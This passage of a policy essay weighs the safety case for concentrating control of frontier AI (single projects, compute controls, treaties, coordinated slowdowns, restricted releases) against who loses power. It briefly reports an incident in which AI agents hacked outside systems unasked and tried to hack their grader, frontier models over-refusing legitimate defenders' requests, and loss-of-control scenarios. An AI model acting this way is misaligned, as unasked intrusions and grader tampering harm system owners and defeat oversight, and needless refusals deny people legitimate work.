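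Turkey is the main illustration, and it fits either reading. After a failed coup in 2016, President Erdoğan declared an emergency, and his government then jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups. Few of those people can have had anything to do with the coup. But Turkish democracy had been weakening for years, so Erdoğan might have done the same things without the emergency, only more slowly.

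Natural disasters help separate the two explanations, since no leader can create one to gain power. If emergency powers are dangerous in themselves, democracies should also decline after governments declare emergencies over floods and earthquakes. The political scientist Patrick Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, finds a decline after man-made emergencies but not after natural disasters. This suggests that much of Lührmann and Rooney's result comes from the leaders and the crises, not from the powers alone.

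*Climate Disasters Are Putting Democracies to the Test*, from IGCC, a University of California research institute, reports contrary evidence. It found that natural disasters made democratic backsliding 1.5 times more likely, and it attributes this mainly to emergency measures that are difficult to reverse. The two findings are compatible to some extent, because IGCC studied repeated disasters and found the danger greatest where the state was too weak to deal with public grievances. People whose government has failed them after three floods may turn to an authoritarian even if nobody has declared an emergency.

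Another approach is to study powers written into law long before a crisis. *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict* covers the emergency provisions of all democracies since 1816, including 147 constitutions. It uses how specific a country's constitution is to predict how strong its emergency powers are, then tests whether stronger powers lead to more international conflict. It finds that they do, because they give leaders a reason to provoke conflicts. If so, powers meant to protect people from war can make it more likely. The method works only if how specific a constitution is has no other connection with war, but a country with dangerous neighbours might well write its constitution differently.

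All of these studies except IGCC's rely on formal emergency powers or declarations, so they miss much of what governments do without them. The Israel Democracy Institute examined five stable democracies that became substantially more authoritarian. Their leaders used formal emergency powers, but they also used equivalent powers under other names and described ordinary political measures as urgent necessities. Because the institute chose countries that had already declined, its study can't show how often emergencies lead to decline. It does suggest that a government can do similar damage without declaring an emergency, and the PATRIOT Act and section 702 were both ordinary legislation.

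Peltz also finds that courts and a strong opposition reduce the abuse of emergency powers. Posner and Vermeule could accept that this is true of weak democracies and reply that America in 2001 was not one. They would then be relying on courts and legislators to prevent abuse while advising them to defer to the executive.

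## The safety case for putting AI under the control of a few

The powers described so far let governments watch, search or detain people. Proposals for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, concern who may have the technology at all. Many of them amount to concentrated AI control, under which a few companies or governments decide who may build, inspect or use such systems. As with the earlier powers, the argument is that most people would give up a freedom, in this case to build or use the strongest AI, so that fewer people die in a disaster.

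### The dangers that supporters have in mind

Misuse is the easiest danger to picture. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. An AI that explained step by step how to make and spread a pathogen might let a similar group kill far more. They report that some AI systems without safeguards already beat experts on many virology tests. Doing well on these tests doesn't show that a system could help a beginner produce a weapon, which also takes laboratory skill. They also think attackers have the advantage, because a pathogen can spread faster than anyone can develop a cure, and power and water companies sometimes leave known software flaws unfixed for years.

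A company can train its model to refuse such requests. But it loses that control if somebody publishes or steals the model's weights, the numbers set during training, because anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Nobody can recall weights once they are public.

The risk that a dangerous model's weights escape grows with the number of developers. Suppose each developer has an independent 2 percent chance a year of letting its model's weights escape. With thirty developers, the chance that at least one set escapes is about 45 percent a year. With three it is about 6 percent, and with one it is 2 percent. Going from thirty developers to three therefore removes most of the risk. Going from three to one removes much less, and would remove none if the single project were such an attractive target that its weights were three times as likely to escape.

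Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Hendrycks and colleagues are especially worried about AI that does AI research by itself. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that works at 100 times human speed. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, they think the people in charge would very probably lose control.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thinks the early stages have begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. He also cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small,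 but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. That forecast is his own judgement. The incident is better evidence, since it shows agents ignoring the limits of their task on a large scale.

Competition makes both dangers worse. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton said that a more than three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere would be too high. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk above 10 percent rather than fall behind a rival. Companies face the same pressure. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious competitor was overtaking it.

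Suppose a hasty company has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a careful one has a 1 percent chance. If two companies both hurry, the chance of a disaster is 19 percent. If only one slows down, the chance is still about 11 percent, and the hasty company takes the lead. Merging them into one careful project would cut the chance to 1 percent. But a rule that made both companies careful would cut it to 2 percent, so nearly all the benefit comes from caution rather than from having a single developer. The best reason to want few developers may be that such a rule is easier to enforce on two companies than on fifty.

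### One government-led project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. Hastings-Woodhouse considers what would happen if the American government put all AGI development into one project under its direct control. She takes no position on whether it should, and she leaves the danger of concentrated power for others to examine. Her proposals therefore describe how a cautious government might run such a project, and a real government might act differently.

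The government could exclude everyone else without a ban. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can make companies accept defence contracts and can control the distribution of supplies. A president might use these powers to claim so much computing equipment that nobody outside the project could train a frontier model. Lawyers disagree about whether he could do so without Congress or the courts.

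Inside the project, a civilian board of technical experts would decide whether to train each larger model and whether to use it for research. Congress would make the board's decisions legally binding. Before each stage, the engineers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, but extending the halt would require approval from more senior people. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write an adequate safety case for a very advanced model, so she expects such a project to need pauses.

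She thinks its main advantage is that it could set one standard for when to pause, without the risk that the least careful company would win. She also cites a RAND report that found companies may be unable to protect their weights from determined foreign states without government help.

But a national project would end only the race between American companies. Hastings-Woodhouse herself warns that its leaders might tolerate some risk of catastrophe for fear that an adversary would overtake them. Hendrycks and colleagues reject the idea. They argue that satellites could easily spot the facility, and that China would not wait quietly while the United States tried to gain permanent dominance or risked losing control. They therefore expect a project meant to secure the country to provoke sabotage or an attack. If they are right, the merger in the example above would leave two governments rushing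 in place of the two companies.

### Control of computing power

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the best thing for a government to withhold, if it wants to stop others from training frontier AI, is compute, the specialised chips that do the calculations. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but chips are physical objects. A large training run needs thousands of them and a great deal of electricity, which makes it hard to hide. Officials can count the chips and measure what they do. A handful of companies dominate the main steps in making them, so a government with influence over those companies can decide who gets chips.

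Sastry and colleagues list ways to use this influence without endorsing all of them. Governments could keep an international register of chips, require companies to report large training runs, or limit how many chips anyone can connect. They could also set up chips so that a risky training run needs the consent of several parties. Depending on which option a government picks, the same control over chips could put everyone under the same limit, divide authority among rivals, or give one country a monopoly.

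They themselves list the centralisation and concentration of power among the risks of controlling compute, along with threats to privacy. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, using these controls only for dangers that justify acting in advance, reviewing them periodically, and adding procedural safeguards. They also admit that better algorithms could weaken the controls, and that some narrow but dangerous models need little compute.

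Since then, American policy has moved back and forth. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Earlier that month, the Biden administration had issued a rule on chip exports to most of the world, which the Trump administration withdrew in May. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which are powerful but not its best, to approved customers in China. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supported three bills to tighten the controls in late 2026. The federal government has used its influence over chips mostly to hold back China, and has done much less to monitor what American companies train.

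### Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists

Hendrycks and colleagues want to treat AI chips as governments treat enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence for each high-end chip and would have to report where it went. The chips could measure signal delays to work out which country they were in, and shut down if smuggled. Companies would protect their weights well enough to defeat terrorists and disloyal employees. They would also use a form of restricted release, checking who their customers were before helping them with work such as research on viruses. Governments would agree never to allow publication of the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist.

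They want to exclude "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states, but they don't try to deny advanced AI to China. Protecting model weights from a superpower, they say, would take years and drive out the Chinese researchers American companies depend on. They prefer to give China reasons to guard its own chips, because neither country gains if terrorists get them.

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence between the great powers. They think any state that tried to monopolise superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost everything, would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Spies could tamper with training data, and hackers could damage a data centre's cooling systems. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this threat already exists and want governments to make it explicit, in the hope of preventing a reckless bid for dominance.

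Control would therefore remain with several states and their companies, each afraid of the others. This arrangement is less concentrated than a single project, but it requires every government to judge correctly when a rival has gone too far, and a mistake could start a war. Countries that are neither great powers nor pariahs would also have no vote, although a disaster would affect them too.

### A halt for everyone

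The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes superintelligence would probably kill everyone, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run above 10²⁴ operations, roughly a twentieth of what outside researchers think OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. Members would have to register any group of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s and keep it where inspectors could monitor it. The treaty would also ban some research and allow members to act against a country that refused to comply, using force as a last resort.

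Existing AI systems could stay in use, but nobody, including the governments that enforced the treaty, could lawfully build much stronger ones. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a similar ban. Their bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026).

Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary halt would fail because armies want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it, and because without inspections each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The chip rules in MIRI's draft address the inspection problem but not the military demand, and the draft would need two rivals to agree that they are both better off without the technology. Such an agreement may be unlikely today, but that could change if both governments came to believe that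 they would lose control of what they built. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that even a government trying to build AGI should pay for research on inspection methods, so that it can still choose a halt.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build it first and that its benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei gives no good grounds for this last belief, and asks whether he would support a pause that included everyone. The question is fair because the worry about authoritarian states disappears if they stop too.

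### Slowing down together

The idea of a coordinated slowdown is older than Amodei's essays. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) describes four versions. In each, developers stop work when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. In the weakest version, each company decides for itself under public pressure. In the second, companies agree in advance on when they will pause. In the third, a single auditor tests every company's models, and if one model fails, all participating companies pause. In the strongest, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

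Competition law is the main obstacle to the versions that rely on agreements. It generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, since such agreements can keep prices high. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that AI companies fear working together on safety would bring antitrust investigations, and that Anthropic has asked regulators to explain what they allow. In its charter, OpenAI goes further and promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. That would end a race by combining two of the world's most powerful companies, the kind of outcome antitrust law exists to prevent.

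*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes how Amodei called in June 2026 for outside testing of models above a compute threshold and for government power to block those that posed unacceptable risks. In September he proposed that every frontier company should give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He says the aim is to give companies time to make their models safe and outsiders time to check them, not to halt training. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

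His outline for legislation was published on 30 November. Common Dreams reports that it would require companies to assess the risks before training an advanced model, and that they might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic has started by setting itself a 14-day wait, and has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. The postponement is a real sacrifice for a company in a race, but the gap between 14 and 60 days shows how much harder it is for a company to slow down alone.

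Other companies quickly agreed in general terms. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he would admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither had endorsed the whole plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. For anyone worried about concentration, his version would be worse than a slowdown or a public release, because the companies would keep developing stronger systems and only they would have them.

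The evaluators were supposed to make promises checkable. According to Mowshowitz, by early December the companies were giving the evaluators access, but not to everything an employee could see, partly to protect trade secrets.

Governments were less enthusiastic. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The White House later signed an accord with AI companies, which Amodei says advocates steps similar to his evaluators. The White House also set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, which Romero quotes, accused Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly.

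The accusation has some basis. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop unauthorised distillation, which is training a cheaper model on a better one's answers. He also writes that pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". American companies would therefore keep their places as they slowed down together, and China would also slow down and stay behind them. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, which gives Amodei, its chief executive, an obvious interest in rules that preserve its position. That doesn't make his safety argument wrong, but it is a good reason to want someone else to write the rules.

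### Restricting everyone and empowering a few

People often discuss these proposals as if they all involved the same sacrifice. They differ in what the leaders could still do afterwards:

| Proposal | Who could still build stronger AI | Who could not |
|---|---|---|
| One government-led project | The American government and its contractors | All other American developers |
| Non-proliferation | The great powers and their companies | Terrorists, pariah states and anyone else without access to the chips |
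| Coordinated slowing | Companies that pass the tests and wait | Companies that fail, and China as far as the chip controls work |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Nobody in the United States, once AI counts as superintelligent | Everyone there, including the leading companies |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Nobody, above the limit | Everyone, including the United States and China |

A single project gives its controllers an ability that they forbid others to have, while a halt gives it to nobody. Waldron's suspicion of power therefore applies much more strongly to the project, since a government can't turn a superintelligent system against its critics if no such system exists. A halt would still give some power to the people who inspect data centres and to whoever chooses them, but the power to inspect chips is much less dangerous than sole possession of the strongest AI.

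A halt that binds everyone can still be a bad rule. If Amodei is right that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, people who are ill now would bear much of the burden of a long halt. A treaty for a temporary halt also has to settle who may resume first. If that is whoever has the most chips, the treaty will only have delayed the concentration of power.

Coordinated slowing is harder to classify. Like a halt, it would restrict the leading companies most, through tests and waiting periods. But only companies that can afford to train a frontier model can use the permission it gives, and the export controls apply to only one side. Its effect on the concentration of control will depend largely on whether outsiders can pass the same tests and then compete.

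### Would open access spread power?

Opponents of chip controls say that the controls concentrate power. Some of them would instead publish the weights of the strongest models. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, replies that open access would concentrate power too, because few people could afford to run the strongest systems.

Suppose one copy of a published model needs eight expensive chips. A university with 800 chips can run 100 copies, a company with 800,000 chips can run 100,000, and most households can't run any. All of them have the same file, but the company can do a thousand times as much work with it as the university. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly expect a country's power to depend on how many AI chips it has as well as how capable its systems are.

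Replacing a large workforce or dominating a market might take thousands of copies of a model, so publishing the weights would mostly help those who already own the hardware to run them. But explaining how to make a pathogen might take only one copy. Open access could therefore spread the ability to cause a disaster much more evenly than it would spread wealth or influence.

Openness still achieves something, despite Aguirre's argument. Publishing a model's weights takes away the developer's power to decide who may use it, even though the owners of large data centres keep most of the capacity to run it. Someone who owns no chips can rent them, and if many companies offer the same model, none of them can cut a customer off from it or secretly change how it behaves. Hardware prices also fall, so a model that only large companies can run today may run on a much cheaper machine in a few years.

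## Who loses and who is protected under concentrated AI control

The worry that safety rules would give a few people control of AI is older than most of the proposals just described. In 2023 the white paper "Frontier AI Regulation" suggested safety standards for the most powerful models, which governments might enforce by licensing developers. Many of its authors had ties to OpenAI or Google. In July of that year Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, attacked the idea in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023).

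Howard compares a general-purpose model to a pen or a computer, because nobody can guarantee that its users will never do harm with it. A regulator who demands such a guarantee will have to keep the model from the public and let people use it only through a narrow service such as ChatGPT. The developer's staff keep the full model and can retrain it, study its weights and use it to build a better one, so their lead grows. Howard expects everyone who wants power to seek the same access, by training a model, stealing one, or getting a job at the company or the agency that regulates it. He thinks the licensing board would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

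He would regulate how people use AI instead. People who did harm with it would be liable, and anyone connecting it to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose this and sometimes pass safety checks first. He argues that a model only calculates numbers until somebody uses it, so developing one can't be harmful. This argument was more convincing in 2023 than it is now, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 did so during a test of their hacking skills, not while serving a customer. In a later essay, *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), Howard distinguishes releasing a model's weights from deploying a system built on them, and he counts a company's internal use as deployment. A rule about deployment in that sense could have covered the test, but it would also have interfered with development, which he wanted to leave alone.

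Howard's claim that weights are too easy to copy for controls to work is also in tension with his claim that controls would give a small group overwhelming power. If thousands of people have stolen copies, the group isn't small. He could answer that people who obey the law would still lack copies, and he does count organised crime among the "haves", but then his argument depends on weights leaking to criminals and hardly anyone else.

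Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, from the same year, has 1,821 signatures, including those of the security expert Bruce Schneier and the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa. The signatories accept that people can abuse open models, but say that people can abuse proprietary ones too, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They admit that they disagree about how developers should release open models. The statement is too short to include evidence. Several signatories also had an interest in the issue because they worked for companies such as Meta and Mistral, which were publishing the weights of their own models, though this doesn't make their argument wrong.

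Arvind Narayanan, who also signed, and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor give a fuller argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They admit that policymakers face a dilemma, because there are two dangers and the remedy for each makes the other worse. Concentrating AI in a few hands would help if the main danger is a superintelligence that nobody can control, but spreading it widely among defenders would be better if the main danger is people using AI for terrorism, cyberwar or exploitation.

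Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly, as earlier technologies did, so they worry more about people than about AI itself. They recommend resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They argue that keeping AI in a few hands creates single points of failure. If most software relies on one model, a flaw in that model exposes every program that uses it, much as shared flaws let worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s. A society that relied on keeping model weights secret would also be unprepared if they leaked.

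*AI as Normal Technology* holds that a state shouldn't restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that some AI rules do this. The principle is attractive, but it can also be used against the belief that AI is normal, which is itself controversial and is disputed in a reply titled *AI is Not Normal Technology*. Someone who rejects that belief could ask why other people's optimism should expose her to the danger.

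Kapoor and Narayanan come close to the distributive critique in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) when they object to measures that restrict people who aren't responsible for the harm. If a government forbids a company to release a model, the burden falls on the company and on everyone who would have used the model well, not on the few criminals who would have misused it. But they also write that such measures are "morally satisfying" because the companies that create the risk bear most of the burden. A company that trains a dangerous model has helped create the risk, unlike a man whom the police detain because of his nationality. Their objection is stronger when applied to the public, who created no risk and may lose a useful tool.

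Waldron was writing about terrorism, and none of these critics cites him in making these objections. Applying his distributive matrix to AI therefore extends his argument in a way that neither he nor they proposed.

### The matrix for AI

Suppose a government decides, for the sake of safety, that only two or three companies may build frontier AI. Here is how each group would fare compared with a world in which anyone who could afford to build it was free to do so, assuming that the restriction works as its supporters hope:

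| Group | Freedom to build, inspect and use | Political voice | Safety from catastrophe | Safety from ordinary attack | Safety from the controllers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers | keep all of it | grows | rises | rises first | little to fear |
| Their chosen partners | can use, but not build | grows slightly | rises | rises early | falls slightly |
| Other developers and researchers | lose the most | shrinks | rises | rises later | falls |
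| Citizens of the host state | lose some use | keep the vote, lose influence | rises | rises later | falls |
| People elsewhere | may lose most use | had little, keep less | rises | rises last, if at all | falls furthest |

Supporters of concentrated control mostly have the catastrophe column in mind, where everybody gains. The other columns are where the groups differ.

Few people would lose the freedom to build advanced AI models, because few could afford to build them anyway. Howard estimated in 2023 that training GPT-4 might have cost about $100 million, which large companies and most governments could pay. Many more people would lose the freedom to inspect the models. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if only a few companies know how to build the best models, only those companies' researchers will have the deep access that safety research needs. The public would then depend on whoever controls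 the models for evidence that the restriction was still necessary, much as the citizens of Sagar's Peacestan depended on their government for evidence of an invasion.

Enforcing the rule might also reduce privacy. Howard quotes the AI policy expert Yo Shavit, who wrote that exhaustive enforcement through hardware would mean policing people's personal computers, which Shavit thought unacceptable. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies to a similar complaint, that tracking AI chips in America and China would create a "global panopticon". The complaint is weak if officials watch only large data centres, as most current proposals suggest, but it would become much stronger if people could train dangerous models at home.

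The loss of political voice is harder to see. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an essay that Howard cites, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI companies with licences could dismiss their critics as outsiders who didn't understand the technology. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) fears a larger loss, in which a handful of giant companies absorb much of economic and social life, and then take over governments or come under government control. A government that got most of its revenue from three companies would have less reason to listen to its voters.

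But Aguirre expects this to come from the present race between companies, with or without a safety rule. A restriction is responsible only for the concentration it adds. He proposes a hard cap on the computing power anyone may use for AI, which would restrict the controllers along with everyone else.

The last column is easy to forget because the controllers are the people offering protection. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argue from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control it. Citizens of the host state can at least vote and go to court, but people elsewhere can do neither. Even chosen partners have to stay on good terms with whoever can cut off their access.

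### The restricted release of Mythos and Astra

A small version of this arrangement already exists. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had remained for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

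Anthropic gave the model to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than forty other organisations that build or maintain important software. It wanted to give defenders a head start because it expected other developers, including some who might not be careful, to have similar models soon. AWS told customers in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) that Amazon would contact the organisations on the list. Maintainers of open-source software could apply.

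OpenAI similarly planned to release GPT-6 Astra widely with safeguards but to reserve its advanced hacking abilities for chosen users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the model, given the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that the first testers included the US government, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations among them.

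| | Mythos | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Who got the full cyber abilities first | Eleven partners and over forty other organisations | A small group of testers, including the US government |
| Who came next | About 150 more organisations, then vetted applicants | Defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue |
| What everyone else could get | Later models with safeguards | Astra with safeguards |
| Reason given | Time for defenders to fix flaws before attackers have such a model | Preventing misuse while helping defenders |

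Both companies also have commercial reasons to care about this market. Fortune reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Commercial motives don't rule out others, and a company that only wanted money could have sold its model to far more people.

The safeguards burden some people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI warned that its checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders found frontier models often refused their requests. OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive model for defenders it had vetted. Two people doing the same job could therefore get very different help, depending on whether OpenAI had approved them.

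Access did widen. In October Anthropic let security teams apply for three levels of access. By late November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists could apply for that model, at about a third of the Preview's price. Everyone else could use Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit dangerous work. OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months and invited groups including local governments, community banks and nonprofits to register interest. This is evidence that a restricted release need not stay restricted, though the companies still decided whom to admit and when.

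Sometimes a government decided who could use an AI model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time. When Anthropic announced that the export controls on it had ended, it said it had restored access for "a set of US organizations" with the US government's approval. A hospital in Kenya or Brazil might benefit from such a model as much as an American hospital, but its patients have no vote in the US, where officials approve which organizations get access.

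The excluded organisations may not have been worse off than if everybody had received the model at once. Suppose that a bank and a hospital each have 100 serious flaws in their systems, 60 in software they share and 40 in programs of their own. If the developer releases its model to everybody at once, attackers and defenders start looking for all 100 on the same day. If the developer instead gives the bank and the makers of the shared software a six-month head start, they fix the 60 shared flaws and the bank's own 40. When attackers get a similar model, the bank has no flaws left and the hospital has 40, provided it has installed its updates.

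The hospital is less safe than the bank, but safer than it would have been under a general release. In the earlier counter-terrorism matrix, the minority ended up in more danger than before the measure. The hospital's complaint is instead that it gained less than it could have, since the developer might have included it too without helping any attackers.

This is close to Kapoor and Narayanan's view. They call Project Glasswing "important but insufficient", because schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies also need help, and because they think open models are only months behind the best closed ones. In 2025 they argued that restricting hacking abilities would be counterproductive as long as tools that find flaws favour defenders. By 2026 they conceded that a restriction might help in the short run. So they no longer disagree much with Anthropic about whether a few months'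 delay is useful, and disagree more about whether governments will use those months to protect everyone else.

### Where the comparison with counter-terrorism fails

Waldron objected that some people were losing their liberty so that others could be safer, but this objection does not apply to safety from extinction. If a restriction prevents everyone from dying, a developer who was refused a licence survives along with the controllers, and his survival takes nothing away from theirs. Safety from extinction is a purer public good than police protection, which Mancur Olson used as an example.

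Safety from smaller disasters is shared less equally. An engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would probably kill more people in places with few hospitals, and a country that controlled the best AI might develop a vaccine for its own citizens first. The entries in the matrix's catastrophe column are therefore the same only for the very worst outcomes.

The liberty at stake is also different from the one a man loses in detention, which is the freedom to go home. A start-up without a licence loses the freedom to train a model on thousands of expensive chips, which few people would call a civil liberty. That restriction looks more like Waldron's speed limit, and governments already decide who may sell medicines or run a nuclear power station.

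Publishing and studying AI are closer to civil liberties. Kapoor and Narayanan note that the American government once used export controls to limit the spread of encryption software, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials eventually lifted these restrictions, and online banking now relies on encryption. A ban on publishing AI research would raise the same concerns about free speech. A ban on publishing model weights is a harder case, because weights are both information and a working tool, and unlike encryption software, they might help someone make a pathogen.

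The freedom to use AI may also become more important. A person who can't use a chatbot today is at a mild disadvantage. If people came to need AI to find work or deal with government offices, a company that cut someone off would do them much more serious harm, even though no list of civil liberties includes access to AI.

Concentrated AI control differs from counter-terrorism most in who gains and who loses. Most counter-terrorism measures make a majority safer and burden a minority. Concentrated AI control could take influence from nearly everyone and give it to a few, so the people who lose influence in the host state could have enough votes to win any election. If Cole is right that majorities take more care when they bear the burden themselves, voters should be more careful about AI control than they were about immigrants' liberty in 2001.

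This is only partly reassuring. Over several years, each citizen would lose a little influence and might not notice. The controllers would gain a great deal, so their motive to lobby for the arrangement would be much stronger than anyone else's motive to oppose it. Olson's own theory predicts that a few people with a lot at stake will often organise better than millions who each have little at stake.

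People elsewhere are in a worse position because they can't vote in the host state. The old comparison with the foreign nationals Cole defended fits them quite well, except that there are billions of them and most will never visit the country that decides.

### How much danger the excluded should accept

Everybody gains from a lower risk of extinction, but some people may still have good reason to oppose a restriction that reduces it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that concentrated control would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone from 5 percent to 3 percent. It would also add a chance *q* that the controllers entrench themselves, so that nobody else can ever remove them.

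Count the catastrophe as a loss of 1, and entrenched rule as a loss of *h* for the people excluded from power. Assume that the two outcomes can't both happen. Without the restriction, an excluded person's expected loss is 0.05. With it, her expected loss is 0.03 + *hq*. She gains only if

*q* < (0.05 − 0.03) / *h*

If entrenched rule would be half as bad for her as the catastrophe, then *h* is 0.5, and she gains only if the added chance of entrenched rule is below 4 percent. At 6 percent, her expected loss rises from 0.05 to 0.06, although she is less likely to die in a catastrophe.

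Other groups would have different limits, because entrenched rule would not be equally bad for all of them:

| Group | How bad entrenched rule is for them, *h* | They gain if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers | 0 | no limit |
| Their chosen partners | 0.1 | 20% |
| Citizens of the host state | 0.25 | 8% |
| People elsewhere | 0.5 | 4% |

If the added chance *q* is 6 percent, everyone gains except people elsewhere, who are most of humanity. The controllers gain however large *q* is, because they share in the safety and have nothing to fear from their own rule.

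The problem is worse if the controllers would enjoy ruling. If they value ruling at 0.2 and expect a 10 percent chance of it, that chance is worth 0.02 to them, so they would prefer concentrated control even if it raised the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to just under 7 percent. They need not be lying about the danger. Like the security agency in Dragu's model, they could understand the risks perfectly and still give everyone else bad advice.

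Supporters of concentration can fairly reply that only the added chance counts. If open competition would probably end with one company or army dominant anyway, a supervised project might add little to the danger, or even reduce it. Then *q* would be close to zero or negative, and the excluded would gain as well.

How large *h* should be is partly a moral question. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose their influence over the future but may remain alive and even prosperous. Their distinction concerns humanity as a whole, whereas under entrenched human rule a few people would keep their influence. It is still a reason to count such rule as less bad than extinction. Rule that people could overthrow after twenty years would be less bad still, and those excluded from power could accept a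 higher chance of it.

Someone who cares mainly about future generations might think extinction is thousands of times worse than any tyranny. For her, *h* is below 0.02, and the formula sets no limit, because even guaranteed tyranny would be better than an extra 2 percent chance of extinction. But a regime that nobody could ever remove would rule those future generations, so she too has a reason to raise *h*.

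Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the whole calculation. They say that estimates of AI risk are personal judgements, unsupported by comparable past events or precise models, and that they often differ by orders of magnitude. The highest chance of entrenched rule that an excluded person could accept varies just as much, so two people with the same values can reach opposite conclusions about the same plan. If concentration would cut the chance of catastrophe from 50 percent to 30 percent, an excluded person with an *h* of 0.5 could accept a 40 percent chance of entrenched rule. If it would cut the chance from 0.5 percent to 0.3 percent, she could accept only a 0.4 percent chance.

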